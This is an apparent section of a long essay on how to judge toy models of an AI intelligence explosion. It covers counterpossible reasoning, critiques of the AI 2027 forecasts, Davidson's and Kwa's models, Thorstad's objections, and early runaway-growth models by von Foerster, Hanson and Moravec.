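Another unsolvable problem is the *validity problem*, which is to decide whether a formula of logic is true whatever its terms stand for. A machine with an oracle for validity could also solve the halting problem, because for every program there is a formula that is valid exactly when the program stops. But it still couldn't decide every truth of arithmetic. So some unsolvable problems are harder than others, which computer scientists discovered by supposing they could solve them. Programmers can use the same reasoning to rule out a tool that always tells whether two programs do the same thing, since it could also solve the halting problem.

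### Conditionals with an impossible "if"

A *counterpossible* is a conditional whose "if" part couldn't have been true, such as "If the validity problem were solvable, the halting problem would be too." Some philosophers doubt that we can learn anything from such sentences.

The doubt comes from the standard account of "if" sentences, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970. On their account, "If the bridge had closed, I would have been late" is true when I am late in all the possible situations that are most like the actual one except that the bridge closes. If the "if" part is impossible, there are no such situations, so the sentence is automatically true, just as "Every unicorn is green" is true because there are no unicorns. If machines could never do all AI research, "If they did, progress would explode" and "If they did, progress would fizzle" would both be true.

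The account has this result only if human-level AI is impossible in the strongest sense, as it would be if mathematics ruled it out, which Landgrebe and Smith claim. If a law of physics ruled it out, many philosophers would say that the law could have been different, and the sentence would be an ordinary conditional.

Jenny argues that computer scientists can't accept the standard account. They say one problem *reduces* to another if a solution to the second would give a solution to the first. On the standard account, every unsolvable problem would reduce to every other, so there would be no differences in their difficulty to study. Jenny concludes that some counterpossibles are false, including "If the validity problem were solvable, arithmetical truth would be too."

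Williamson defends the standard account in *Counterpossibles*, but denies that it makes counterpossibles uninformative. The account implies only that they are true, and a true sentence can still be useless in an argument. On this account, "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true. But Andrew Wiles couldn't have shortened his proof by citing this conditional, because nobody could have known it was true without already having a proof of the theorem. Williamson thinks that people who find some counterpossibles false are relying on a rule of thumb that usually works but fails here. Berto, French and colleagues have defended the common-sense view against him.

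The philosopher Peter Tan has looked for further examples in the natural sciences. One is that diamond would conduct electricity better if its atoms didn't share electrons in covalent bonds, though without those bonds it wouldn't be diamond. Dohrn, in *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles*, replies that we can replace this with a claim about something possible, that the matter now making up a diamond would conduct better if someone broke its bonds. He adds that most of these examples come from philosophers' reconstructions of science and not from scientists' own writing.

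In *Counterpossibles in Science*, McLoone, Grützner and Stuart (2022) showed 86 biologists a standard equation for population growth, which treats the number of rabbits as continuous and so allows two and a half rabbits. Of the 76 who answered, 51 agreed that if some rabbits met the equation's assumptions, their number would eventually equal the *carrying capacity*, the number their habitat can support. Of the 68 who responded to the claim that the rabbits would die out, 54 rejected it. Their answers were unrelated to whether they thought fractional rabbits were possible, and none of those who accepted the first claim said they did so because its "if" part was impossible.

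McLoone and colleagues think many of the 25 biologists who rejected the first claim had misunderstood the mathematics. But some of the 25 said the population would approach the carrying capacity without ever reaching it, which is what the equation implies for a population that starts below that capacity. They were reasoning from the equation more carefully than the researchers expected. About half of those asked, however, thought fractional rabbits were possible in the broadest sense, so for them the conditionals weren't counterpossibles.

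Readers can judge takeoff models without settling the question of truth, because Dohrn offers a test that both sides could use. The test is whether an argument leads from the "if" part to the conclusion using only premises that hold whether or not the "if" part is possible. The argument from validity to halting passes, because programs can be translated into formulas regardless of which problems anyone can solve. No such argument leads from Thomas Hobbes squaring the circle to his becoming Lord Chancellor. On the standard account, it is still true that he would have become Lord Chancellor if he had squared the circle, but Williamson agrees that saying so would add nothing to a discussion of English politics.

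Some sceptics about AI also reason from what they think impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues, for example, begin their proof by supposing that an engineer has a tractable method for learning human behaviour. They suppose this only to refute it, which is a more limited use than modelling it, but they can't object to every inference from an impossible assumption.

### How toy models inform, and whether they explain

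*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) distinguishes *embedded* toy models, which belong to a well-confirmed theory, from *autonomous* ones, which don't. For example, a model of the Sun and a single planet is embedded in Newton's mechanics. A physicist can use Newton's laws to correct the model by adding the other planets, and so find out how far off it was. An embedded model can explain how something actually happens.

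Their main example of an autonomous model is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. People of two colours live on a grid, and each moves if fewer than about 30% of their neighbours share their colour. Segregated areas soon form, although everyone would be content in a mixed one. Real cities never started out randomly mixed, and income affects where people live, so Reutlinger and colleagues say the model explains only how segregation could *possibly* arise. That is enough to refute the claim that segregation must come from strongly racist attitudes. Such a model can also suggest better ones, and it is good for teaching because people can understand it as a whole. Reutlinger and colleagues contrast it with a realistic model of youth unemployment in Stockholm, which tracked 87,924 individuals and which researchers could run but hardly understand.

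Takeoff models are autonomous, meaning that they don't rest on a well-confirmed theory. Jones's equation provides some framework, but it lacks the confirmation that Newton's laws have, and it gives no rule for adding chip factories or rival companies. The natural defence of takeoff models is therefore that they show how an intelligence explosion could happen, but we have granted that it can't. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) describes explanations of how something could happen as essentially showing that it is not impossible, so a sceptic can say that the defence assumes what is in dispute.

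A takeoff model has a narrower use if human-level AI is impossible, but it can still show that a particular obstacle isn't enough to rule out an explosion. For example, growth can be singular even when ideas get harder to find, so anyone who thinks an explosion is impossible needs another reason. This also helps sceptics see which of their arguments to drop.

The economist Robert Sugden's account offers less support for takeoff models. In *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* (2009), he considers the idea that models describe imaginary but credible worlds, and that we draw conclusions about our own world from them by induction. On this view, we can reason from Schelling's grid to Chicago as we might reason from one city to another. But to be credible, a model's assumptions must fit what we know about real causes as well as being consistent, according to a passage from Sugden quoted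 in the University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling*. If people must always do part of the research, a world where machines do all of it fails that requirement.

*It's not a game* is more favourable to toy models. It argues that they can be accurate if we interpret them properly, because a model need not resemble its subject and can give up precision for generality. On this view, a toy model's accuracy depends largely on what the modeller uses it to claim. If a curve reaches infinity in 2031, the modeller would be wrong to say that capability will be infinite that year, but may be right that each doubling will take less time than the last.

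In *It's Just a Feeling*, the philosophers Alexandrova and Northcott deny that the idealised models of mainstream economics explain anything. Their main example is Harold Hotelling's model of two shops on a street. Each shop gains customers by moving towards the other, so both end up in the middle. Many economists feel that this explains why rival shops cluster. But the prediction reverses if travel costs rise with the square of the distance instead of in proportion to it. Alexandrova and Northcott conclude that people understand the result less well than they feel they do, and that an "aha" feeling is poor evidence of an explanation.

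They don't object to a model just because its assumptions are false. Physicists assume frictionless planes, which don't exist, and still make successful predictions. Economists who design auctions get ideas from models, but they need experiments to show which ideas work, and a small detail missing from a model can upset its results. Takeoff models have the same weakness as Hotelling's model, because a slight change in the growth rule, as with Ord's A log A, can decide whether capability ever reaches infinity.

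### The real things a takeoff model can be compared with

We can learn from a model of something impossible when it sets a bound on something real or makes a useful contrast with it. Carnot's engine sets a bound because no real engine working between the same two temperatures can be more efficient. A model with three sexes provides a contrast because comparing it with a two-sex model shows what a further sex would change.

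In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017), the astrophysicist Piet Hut gives the example of the early model of the atom in which electrons orbit the nucleus like planets. Physicists calculated that the electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second. They took this as a sign that the physics was incomplete, not as a forecast, and over the following decades they developed quantum mechanics. Hut thinks that predictions of a technological singularity are just as wrong, and that an infinity in a model shows only that new laws will take over.

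An infinity in a model isn't by itself a reason to throw the model out. Sandberg quotes economists who rejected models on those grounds, using the equation dX/dt = gX^φ, where X is knowledge. They ruled out values of φ above 1, because knowledge would become infinite at a finite date, and values below 1, because it would have started from zero at a finite date. That left only φ = 1, which gives exponential growth, and they reached this result without looking at any data. Sandberg replies that a simple model doesn't have to hold for all time.

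For takeoff, the real things to compare are research by people alone and partly automated research. The table uses the last section's equation for the case where machines can partly substitute for people (σ = 1), with λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 and fixed computing power. Every case starts at the same pace, fast enough that the fully automated laboratory doubles its capability in the first year.

| Human-only share q | Returns exponent r | Years to a thousandfold gain |
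|---|---|---|
| 0 (all machines) | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 15.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 65 |
| 1 (all people) | 0.5 | 98 |

Even if the first row is impossible, it gives a minimum time. A laboratory that needs some human work will take longer than 4.7 years but less than 98. If machines are worse at replacing human work than the equation assumes, the times in the middle rows get longer but stay within the same limits.

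The bound is most informative when λ is less than β. Growth then isn't singular even in the impossible case where machines do everything, so it can't be singular in a laboratory where they do less. We can conclude this without knowing q. If λ is greater than β, the bound doesn't limit how high capability can go and gives only a minimum time.

Comparing the first and last rows answers a question like Fisher's, namely why human science doesn't explode. Each discovery adds to the research workforce in the first row but not in the last. Ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work can't be the whole explanation, because β and λ are the same in both rows.

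A laboratory could also use the model to estimate how far it is from full automation, as an engineer compares a power station's efficiency with the Carnot limit. If the laboratory knew λ and β, and found that r was 0.9 when full automation would give 1.3, the equation would imply that half of its work still depended on people.

### What the sceptic can still answer

The sceptic can reply that a bound is of little use when nothing real comes near it. Real steam power stations reach more than half the efficiency of Carnot's ideal engine. But if people must always do 90% of AI research, the laboratory takes 65 years, which is 14 times the minimum. The model in which people do all the research gives 98 years, so it would then be a much better guide.

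Dohrn's treatment of diamond suggests another reply. If partly automated research is possible, we can model it directly without mentioning machines that do everything. This is right, and nothing in the table requires anyone to believe that q could be zero. The fully automated case is only the easiest to calculate and understand. But a sceptic who accepts the other rows has already accepted a takeoff model with a different value of q.

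The most serious reply is that the model's premises are less secure than Carnot's. Carnot's limit depends on the second law of thermodynamics, which has survived every test so far, while the minimum of 4.7 years depends on values of λ and β estimated from human research. To pass Dohrn's test, these values would have to hold for machines as well. They may not, because copies of one program might coordinate better than people do. If λ were 1 instead of 0.8, a laboratory with a human-only share of 10% would need just 3.7 years, less than the supposed minimum. Alexandrova and Northcott would want the model to predict the progress of partly automated laboratories before anyone relied on it for a limit.

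## Recognising when a toy model has stopped being useful

Few takeoff models have yet made the successful predictions that Alexandrova and Northcott ask for, so readers need quicker ways to tell when to stop relying on one. Disputes over particular models have produced several, and in most cases the modellers replied to their critics.

### Changing the formula

A reader can start by swapping the formula for another that fits the same facts. If the conclusion changes, it came from the formula rather than the facts. Ord's measure, for example, grows by 10%, 20% and then 30% a month without ever becoming infinite. A power law with r = 4.5 grows by about 10%, 15% and 35% over the same three months and reaches the same total. Few people could tell the two apart from rough measurements, but the power law reaches infinity halfway through the fourth month.

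More data would narrow the choice but not settle it. Ord would measure r, check whether it has been rising or falling, and look at how far the generation time can shrink. Near the threshold, tiny differences decide the outcome, and estimates of r for AI software lie on both sides of the threshold. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* adds that the measures behind those estimates are very imperfect.

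The same problem arose with the AI 2027 scenario. In April 2025 its forecasters published a model of when a company would have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The model covers arrival rather than takeoff, but it uses the same kind of growth equation. One version extrapolated METR's time horizons. In a little under half of its simulations, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

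The computational physicist titotal (2025) worked out what this implies in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, even before allowing for AI speeding up the research. The starting horizon of 15 minutes doesn't appear in the sum, so a horizon of one nanosecond would also become infinite in 45 months.

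*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) answers this well. It argues that doublings get easier because the AI gets more capable, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, so with this correction the first doubling would take 16 years and all the doublings together about 163.

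But this answer doesn't explain why the reduction should be 10%. With a 5% reduction, the 45 months become 90, and with no reduction the horizon never becomes infinite. titotal could find no explanation for the 10% figure. The original simulations used it in every run, though Lifland later let it vary.

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data, which then had only 11 points. Each curve has three adjustable numbers, each grows faster than an exponential, and they fit about equally well. On one of them the horizon is infinite by 2030, and on the other it is a few months. By making different choices about which data to trust, titotal drew six curves that put the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to 2035, or never.

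The forecasters agreed that many curves fit. They defended theirs by arguing that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so the horizon must reach infinity at some point if anyone ever builds one. This is a reasonable argument about the end of the curve, but we can infer little from it about the next few years, which the forecast was meant to predict.

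A model's results can also depend on its structure even when it contains no growth formula. Kokotajlo's *Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)* simulates a civilisation that works on research projects, each of which is a list of tasks. Finishing a project lets the civilisation do new types of task and do some old ones faster. The computer generates the projects and their rewards at random. The number of finished projects usually grew exponentially or faster, and its graph sometimes ended in a nearly vertical line.

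Kokotajlo could change many of the toy model's settings, including the number of task types that technology could never speed up. These settings affected how long everything took but rarely the shape of the curve. He had expected a fixed research budget to slow progress a lot, yet growth still seemed to shoot up.

Kokotajlo distrusted this result, although it looks robust. He worried that it held across the settings he had thought to offer but depended on assumptions he had made hastily, such as the probability distributions that generate the projects. Each project in the model could be finished in only one way, whereas real researchers often find another. He had never seen steady growth followed by stagnation, but thought this might be because he hadn't tried hard to produce it. The explosion also depended on what he measured, since the share of tasks that research had sped up rose in a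 jumpy but roughly straight line from 0 to 100%.

Some structural assumptions are visible only in the code. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model depends on how much computing power it takes to automate each share of human cognitive work. The user sets the requirement for all the work and its ratio to the requirement for the easiest 20%, and a formula calculates the rest. A critic raised the requirement for the hardest tasks 1,000-fold and left the 20% requirement unchanged. The formula then lowered the requirement for the easiest 5% of tasks by a factor of about 12. In the simulation, investors noticed AI's potential about two and a half years sooner, although the critic's assumption was only about the hardest tasks.

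### Formality without evidence

titotal has no objection to toy models as an intellectual exercise. The complaint was about people treating "shoddy toy models as rigorous research" and basing life decisions on them.

The most telling examples are parts of the AI 2027 model that its simulation didn't use. The forecasters' preferred method starts from the date when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Their documentation shows a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation code doesn't contain it. The forecasters entered the dates themselves. Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed their estimates, but one forecaster's most likely date was well outside the curve's 80% range. A widely shared graph of AI 2027's prediction didn't come from the model either. Lifland compared it with real simulation runs and agreed that it didn't represent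 them.

Running a model backwards is a good way to find such problems. When titotal did this, the model put the speed of AI research in 2022 at about 0.6 times what people could manage without AI, which makes no sense. The forecasters traced the result to a bug. The *Response to titotal's critique* explains that, halfway through a simulation, their code multiplied research speed by 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87.

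Fixing the bug moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* also gives the combined effect of all the corrections, most of which came from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. With Lifland's settings, the corrections together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

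The forecasters accepted these corrections and paid each critic $500, but still denied that the model was bad. They argued that people can't avoid relying on some view of when AI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, weighs a large payment now against benefits spread over a career. If she ignores AI, she is in effect assuming that it is far off. The forecasters thought it better to combine intuition with a flawed model than to rely on intuition alone.

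They also pointed out that publishing a model lets other people correct it, as had just happened. *The practical value of flawed models*, which admired titotal's critique, had already used the model's code to set the probability of the disputed curve to about zero. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought that much of the dispute was about how closely a model must match past data, and that titotal sometimes demanded too much.

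titotal showed that the simulations added much less evidence than they appeared to, but not that the forecast was wrong. By November 2026, other evidence had led the group to expect an even more capable system, a superhuman AI researcher, in 2027.

Davidson had a similar argument with a critic in 2025, after he and Tom Houlden tried to estimate how quick and how big a software intelligence explosion would be. The critic thought the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs justified. Davidson answered that the model itself was four lines of code, and that the paper was long because he had tried to estimate each input from several angles.

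The critic replied that this was the problem. The size of an explosion depends on how much room there is for improvement. The paper estimated the gap between the learning efficiency of the human brain and the limit at 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, or roughly 4 to 10 years of progress at the recent pace. That included the gain from better data, which it put at no less than 3-fold and plausibly 300-fold. The critic asked why the gain from data couldn't be 3,000-fold or 3-million-fold, and found no argument in the paper that ruled those figures out.

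Davidson had got the figures for the limit by asking people with relevant expertise to guess, and he conceded that his range was too narrow. But he didn't think this was a flaw in the model. Nobody knows how far software can improve, so nobody knows how big an explosion would be, and he thought a good model's results should reflect that uncertainty. Writing down the equations also lets other people put in their own guesses. He removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its aim and added warnings about guesswork. An earlier draft had contained more warnings, but reviewers had found them excessive.

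Davidson's defence works for readers who change the inputs and see what happens, but not for those who read only the headline result, which largely reflects a guess about the limit. Before trusting a long analysis, it is worth finding the input that most affects the result and checking where its value came from.

### Claims the model can't support

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that philosophers have drawn conclusions about takeoff that their evidence doesn't support. He grants for the sake of argument that machines could approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then grow ever faster until it was several orders of magnitude greater than ours. In one of Bostrom's models of such growth, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

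Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt.

- Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find. For each billion dollars of research spending, US regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can slow a whole process.
- Growth runs into physical limits. The best chips already have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom.
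- Performance grows more slowly than computing power. The best circuits had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent.

Chalmers assumed that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His main support was a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He thought the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, so it can't show that returns will hold up through many rounds of self-improvement.

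Thorstad makes a similar objection to Bostrom, who suggested that the first computer emulation of a human brain might be easy to improve. Thorstad agrees that the first improvements might come quickly, as they do with most new technologies, but sees no reason to think they would continue all the way to superintelligence.

These criticisms are right. Recent models already include much of what Thorstad says they neglect, which is the best reply to his general case. Eth and Davidson, for example, weigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas against the growing number of automated researchers. Thorstad says that even a small decline in research productivity compounds into a very large one over many rounds, but growth in the research workforce compounds too. Suppose machines do all the research, with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5. After ten doublings of software efficiency, each further percentage gain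 is 32 times as hard to find, but the larger workforce does research 256 times as fast, so progress is eight times as fast as at the start. If λ were smaller than β, progress would slow down, as Thorstad expects.

Some of his evidence about performance is also weaker than it looks. He cites the straight-line rise in chess and Go ratings, but these ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so a straight line means that strength grew exponentially. His examples from weather forecasting and protein folding don't have this problem. He asks his opponents for a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate, although it isn't the quantity that drives a self-improvement loop.

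Thorstad thinks it "should be uncontroversial" that the singularity hypothesis is false. Estimates of returns fall on both sides of the threshold, so they don't justify that confidence or Good's "unquestionably". A takeoff model can support the claim that progress would keep accelerating if returns stayed high enough. The claim that they *will* stay high enough through several orders of magnitude needs separate evidence, and Thorstad is right that his opponents have offered little.

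A conclusion can also hold in a model but not in the world. Davidson concluded from his 2023 model that, for a given difficulty of human-level AI, a slower takeoff means that such AI arrives earlier. This is true in the model because a slower takeoff starts sooner, and early AI then attracts money and helps with the research. But a critic pointed out that whatever makes takeoff slow in practice, such as the difficulty of fitting AI into companies, may also delay everything else. Davidson had changed one setting while holding the others fixed, which may not be possible in reality.

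### Choosing the model that gives the expected answer

When several formulas fit the evidence, modellers may prefer one whose results they already believe. Sandberg saw signs of this in growth economics, where published models generally seemed to avoid explosive growth through the choice of equation. The economists who rejected every equation with an infinity in it had earlier amended a model partly to avoid such growth. Anyone who cites such models as evidence against explosive growth is therefore citing an assumption. The choice of equation matters a great deal, because Sandberg found that even slightly increasing returns generally lead to radical growth.

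People who expect an explosion can make the same mistake. The RE-Bench curve in AI 2027's documentation levels off at a score the forecasters had to choose. They chose 2.0, compared with their estimate of 1.5 for the best human, and reported that any ceiling from 1.75 to 2.25 gave similar dates. titotal pointed out that all of these ceilings are above human level. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never match the best human. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, the curve had already almost levelled off. titotal didn't believe that result either, and concluded that nobody can predict a ceiling from this kind of data.

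Ceilings matter in later models too. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for the share of coding that AI can do levels off at 105%, so AI reaches 100% at some finite level of capability. In the simpler model that METR published in February 2026, the curve for the share of all AI research that AI can do approaches 100% but never reaches it. Whether the share that only humans can do can fall to zero therefore depends on a five-point difference in the ceiling, and no data yet support either figure. Thomas Kwa, METR's modeller, calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary and his own choice deliberately conservative.

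Modellers can take precautions. Kwa stated which way his main assumptions leaned, so readers know that those assumptions are more likely to make his dates too late than too early. Lifland tested his own curve by estimating how hard each doubling of the time horizon would be, without looking at what his estimates implied. According to the *Response to titotal's critique*, the estimates implied that the curve made doublings shrink too fast at short horizons compared with long ones. He looked for a better curve, found none that was equally simple and kept the old one. This isn't a strong test, since the curve and the estimates came from the same person, but the curve could have failed it, and Lifland reported that it partly did.

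### When something better comes along

A toy model can also lose its use because people have learned more. Kwa's 8-parameter model shows how this happens, because he built it as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, with its 33, which was itself meant to improve on earlier ones. The work took him about 15 hours. The central equation is a version of Jones's:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α C^ζ S^(1 − β).

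S is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ (zeta) measure how much labour and computing power contribute. The term L/(1 − f) applies Amdahl's law again. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so their effective labour rises a hundredfold when f reaches 99%. A second equation makes f rise along an S-shaped curve as software and hardware improve.

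In Kwa's median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research in 2032. By 2035, research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times its starting level, even though people always have to do some of the work.

The model's simplicity made it easier to see where these results come from. The date depends mainly on β and on how much AI has to improve before it can do a given further share of the work. Both would have to be unfavourable to push the date beyond 2036. A reader can also check surprising features by hand. With α = 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds research up by only 2.5 times, so much of the growth in research output comes from extra computing power.

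Kwa replaced time horizons with the share of research that AI can do. Researchers could estimate this share more directly, for example by running trials in which some programmers use AI and others don't.

Because Kwa's model is simpler, it can't describe takeoff. The AI Futures Model treats *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments, as a separate skill that can keep improving after AI has automated coding, which takes about six more parameters. Without it, Kwa can forecast when AI will do most of the research but not how fast progress will be afterwards, and he warns that takeoff could be faster than his equations imply. Both models leave out the effects of AI on the wider economy that feed back into AI progress, but Epoch AI's GATE model includes them.

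Which of the three to use depends on the question. Kwa found that the AI Futures Model's conclusions about when AI will do most AI research mostly held after he simplified the model, so the extra detail added little. Forecasting what happens next requires a model that includes research taste, and estimating how a richer economy affects AI requires one like GATE. But a more detailed model is better only if people know enough to estimate its parameters. titotal argued that extra complications often make a forecast worse when data are sparse and noisy. They also make errors harder to spot, as with the nine-month bug.

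Measurement can replace a model even faster. Kwa had to guess how much AI was helping in early 2026, but by autumn METR was assessing this directly at Anthropic. A company that can measure its own speed-up doesn't need a model to estimate it, but still needs one to predict what the speed-up will lead to.

Toy models become obsolete in this way because human-level AI is getting close. Kwa wanted to test his model on the years before 2026, but thought this was probably impossible because AI had done so little research before 2025. If human-level AI were three centuries away, researchers would have no speed-up to measure and no way to estimate 33 parameters. A model with two or three equations might then be the best available for most of that time.

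## Checking the record of early takeoff models

Between 1960 and 2013, several researchers wrote small models of runaway growth while human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. AI now does part of AI research, so we can compare their models with what has happened so far. Each model combines a mechanism, meaning a claim about what speeds up what, with a date or a way of calculating one, and the mechanisms have held up much better than the dates.

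### Infinite population on a Friday

The oldest of these models has nothing to do with machines. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, modelled the human population. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be different, because they can communicate and join forces against nature. They therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with the size of the population, N:

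(dN/dt)/N = aN^(1/k).

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fitted its model to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had k = 0.99, so the relative growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population. In the notation used for takeoff, r is about 2, as in the model Kremer published 33 years later. The solution is close to N = C/(T − t), in which each doubling takes half of the time remaining before T, when the population would become infinite. The fitted T was 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%.

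Von Foerster and colleagues argued seriously that the fit was reliable. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The day was a Friday, and Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* takes the date as a joke. About 8.3 billion people were alive when the day came.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
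|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The mechanism stopped working long before the population fell below the formula's predictions. Coefficient Giving notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The formula gives only 1.7% for 1968, so the population was growing faster than predicted just as growth began to slow. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still above the predicted level in 1994. Someone who checked only the totals would have thought the formula was working for a quarter of a century after growth began to slow. People watching for an intelligence explosion could make the same mistake if they tracked the level of capability and ignored changes in its doubling time.

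Growth slowed because people had fewer children as they got richer, which the equation leaves out. Later theorists kept the idea that more people can bring faster progress, but changed the rest of the model. According to Sandberg, Sergey Kapitza kept growth driven by the square of the population, but removed the infinity by allowing for the limits of human reproduction. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025) found a single equation that describes population over the past 12,000 years. The doomsday formula, plain exponential growth and the S-shaped logistic curve are all special cases of it, but an equation flexible enough to include all three should fit well.

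The data may not support much more refinement. A researcher who had built an elaborate model of economic history wrote, in a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, that given how bad the data are, "it's not obvious that fancy math gives us more insight" than verbal argument.

### Hanson's three papers of 1998

Hanson wrote three papers on explosive growth in 1998, each with a different mechanism.

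Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argued that a new technology can make the whole economy grow explosively only if it raises the return on the worst project that investors still fund. If it improves only some projects, investors race to be first and use up the extra profit. So the technology has to improve nearly everything at once, and whatever it doesn't improve becomes a bottleneck. Free electricity generation, for example, would make little difference at first, because most of what consumers pay for is delivery. Hanson doubted that any single technology could meet this condition. But he estimated that people had been reinvesting a steadily growing share of their capital since 1750, and that if this trend continued, very fast growth might begin near 2150.

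A few months later, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, considered machines that could replace workers. In this model each input to the economy has a weight. Labour has 0.25, computers have 0.02, and buildings and all other capital have 0.5. General technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. The economy's growth rate is then

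(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%.

The division is there because a growing economy also buys more capital and more computers. Once machines can do every job, labour's weight moves to computers:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%.

In Hanson's model, the economy now doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. With slightly larger weights, the doubling time falls below six months. Hanson held the pace of technological progress fixed, so this faster growth doesn't require machines to improve themselves. Growth speeds up because people can build machine workers as fast as they can pay for them, and those workers keep getting cheaper.

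Hanson also modelled a case in which a fifth of labour's weight stays with people permanently, perhaps because customers prefer human service. The doubling time is then 27 months, which is longer than 18 months but still much shorter than normal. When he also let technology improve with experience, moving just 4% of labour's weight to machines was enough to make growth accelerate without limit. He set this version aside because he wanted conservative estimates.

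The third paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), fitted curves to two million years of world output. A single curve of von Foerster's type reached infinity in 2004, with an average error of 10%. A combination of exponentials for the hunting, farming and industrial eras had an error under 2%, though it had more adjustable parameters. If the next change of era resembled earlier ones, the economy would then double every week or two.

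The dates were much less consistent. In the second paper, Hanson cited the first version of this history, which gave a median date of about 2025 for the economy to begin doubling every one to two years. The world economy grew by about 3% in 2025. A revision in 2000 gave sample dates of 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162 on one form of the model, and 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, on the form he preferred.

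Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson*, asked how Hanson could doubt that any one technology would start very fast growth and also predict a new era of such growth. The mechanisms in Hanson's two papers are compatible, because machines that can do any job might be the rare technology that improves almost every investment. But the dates conflict, because Hanson extrapolated reinvestment in one paper and the sizes of past growth eras in the other.

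### Moravec, Kurzweil and the edge of infinity

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, has one quantity for the world's knowledge, W, and another for computer speed, V. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed, so V = e^W. If people work at a steady pace without help, dW/dt = 1 and computers improve exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers contribute as well, then

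dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1),

where t is negative and reaches zero at the singularity.

This curve is hard to recognise in advance. Suppose people alone double computer speed every two years. Fourteen years before the singularity, speed is still less than 1% above that trend. Machines don't contribute as much as people until the last two years.

Moravec thought his first assumption was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often "steps on the toes" of old knowledge by making it obsolete. (Jones used this phrase for something else, and what Moravec described is closer to the fishing-out effect.) He tried weaker links between knowledge and speed, and was surprised by how far he could weaken them before the singularity disappeared. That happened only when total computing power rose just in proportion to knowledge. If the power of each computer and the number of computers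 both rose in proportion to knowledge, total power rose with the square of knowledge, and the singularity returned.

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec looked for the exact boundary between growth that becomes infinite in finite time and growth that stays finite. If dx/dt is a power of x and x starts at 1, x becomes infinite after one unit of time with an exponent of 2, ten with 1.1 and a hundred with 1.01. He then found, as Ord did again in 2026, that a rule close to x log x gives a double exponential, which stays finite, and that squaring the logarithmic factor brings the singularity back. Multiplying by the logarithm of the logarithm instead made growth faster than the double exponential but kept it finite.

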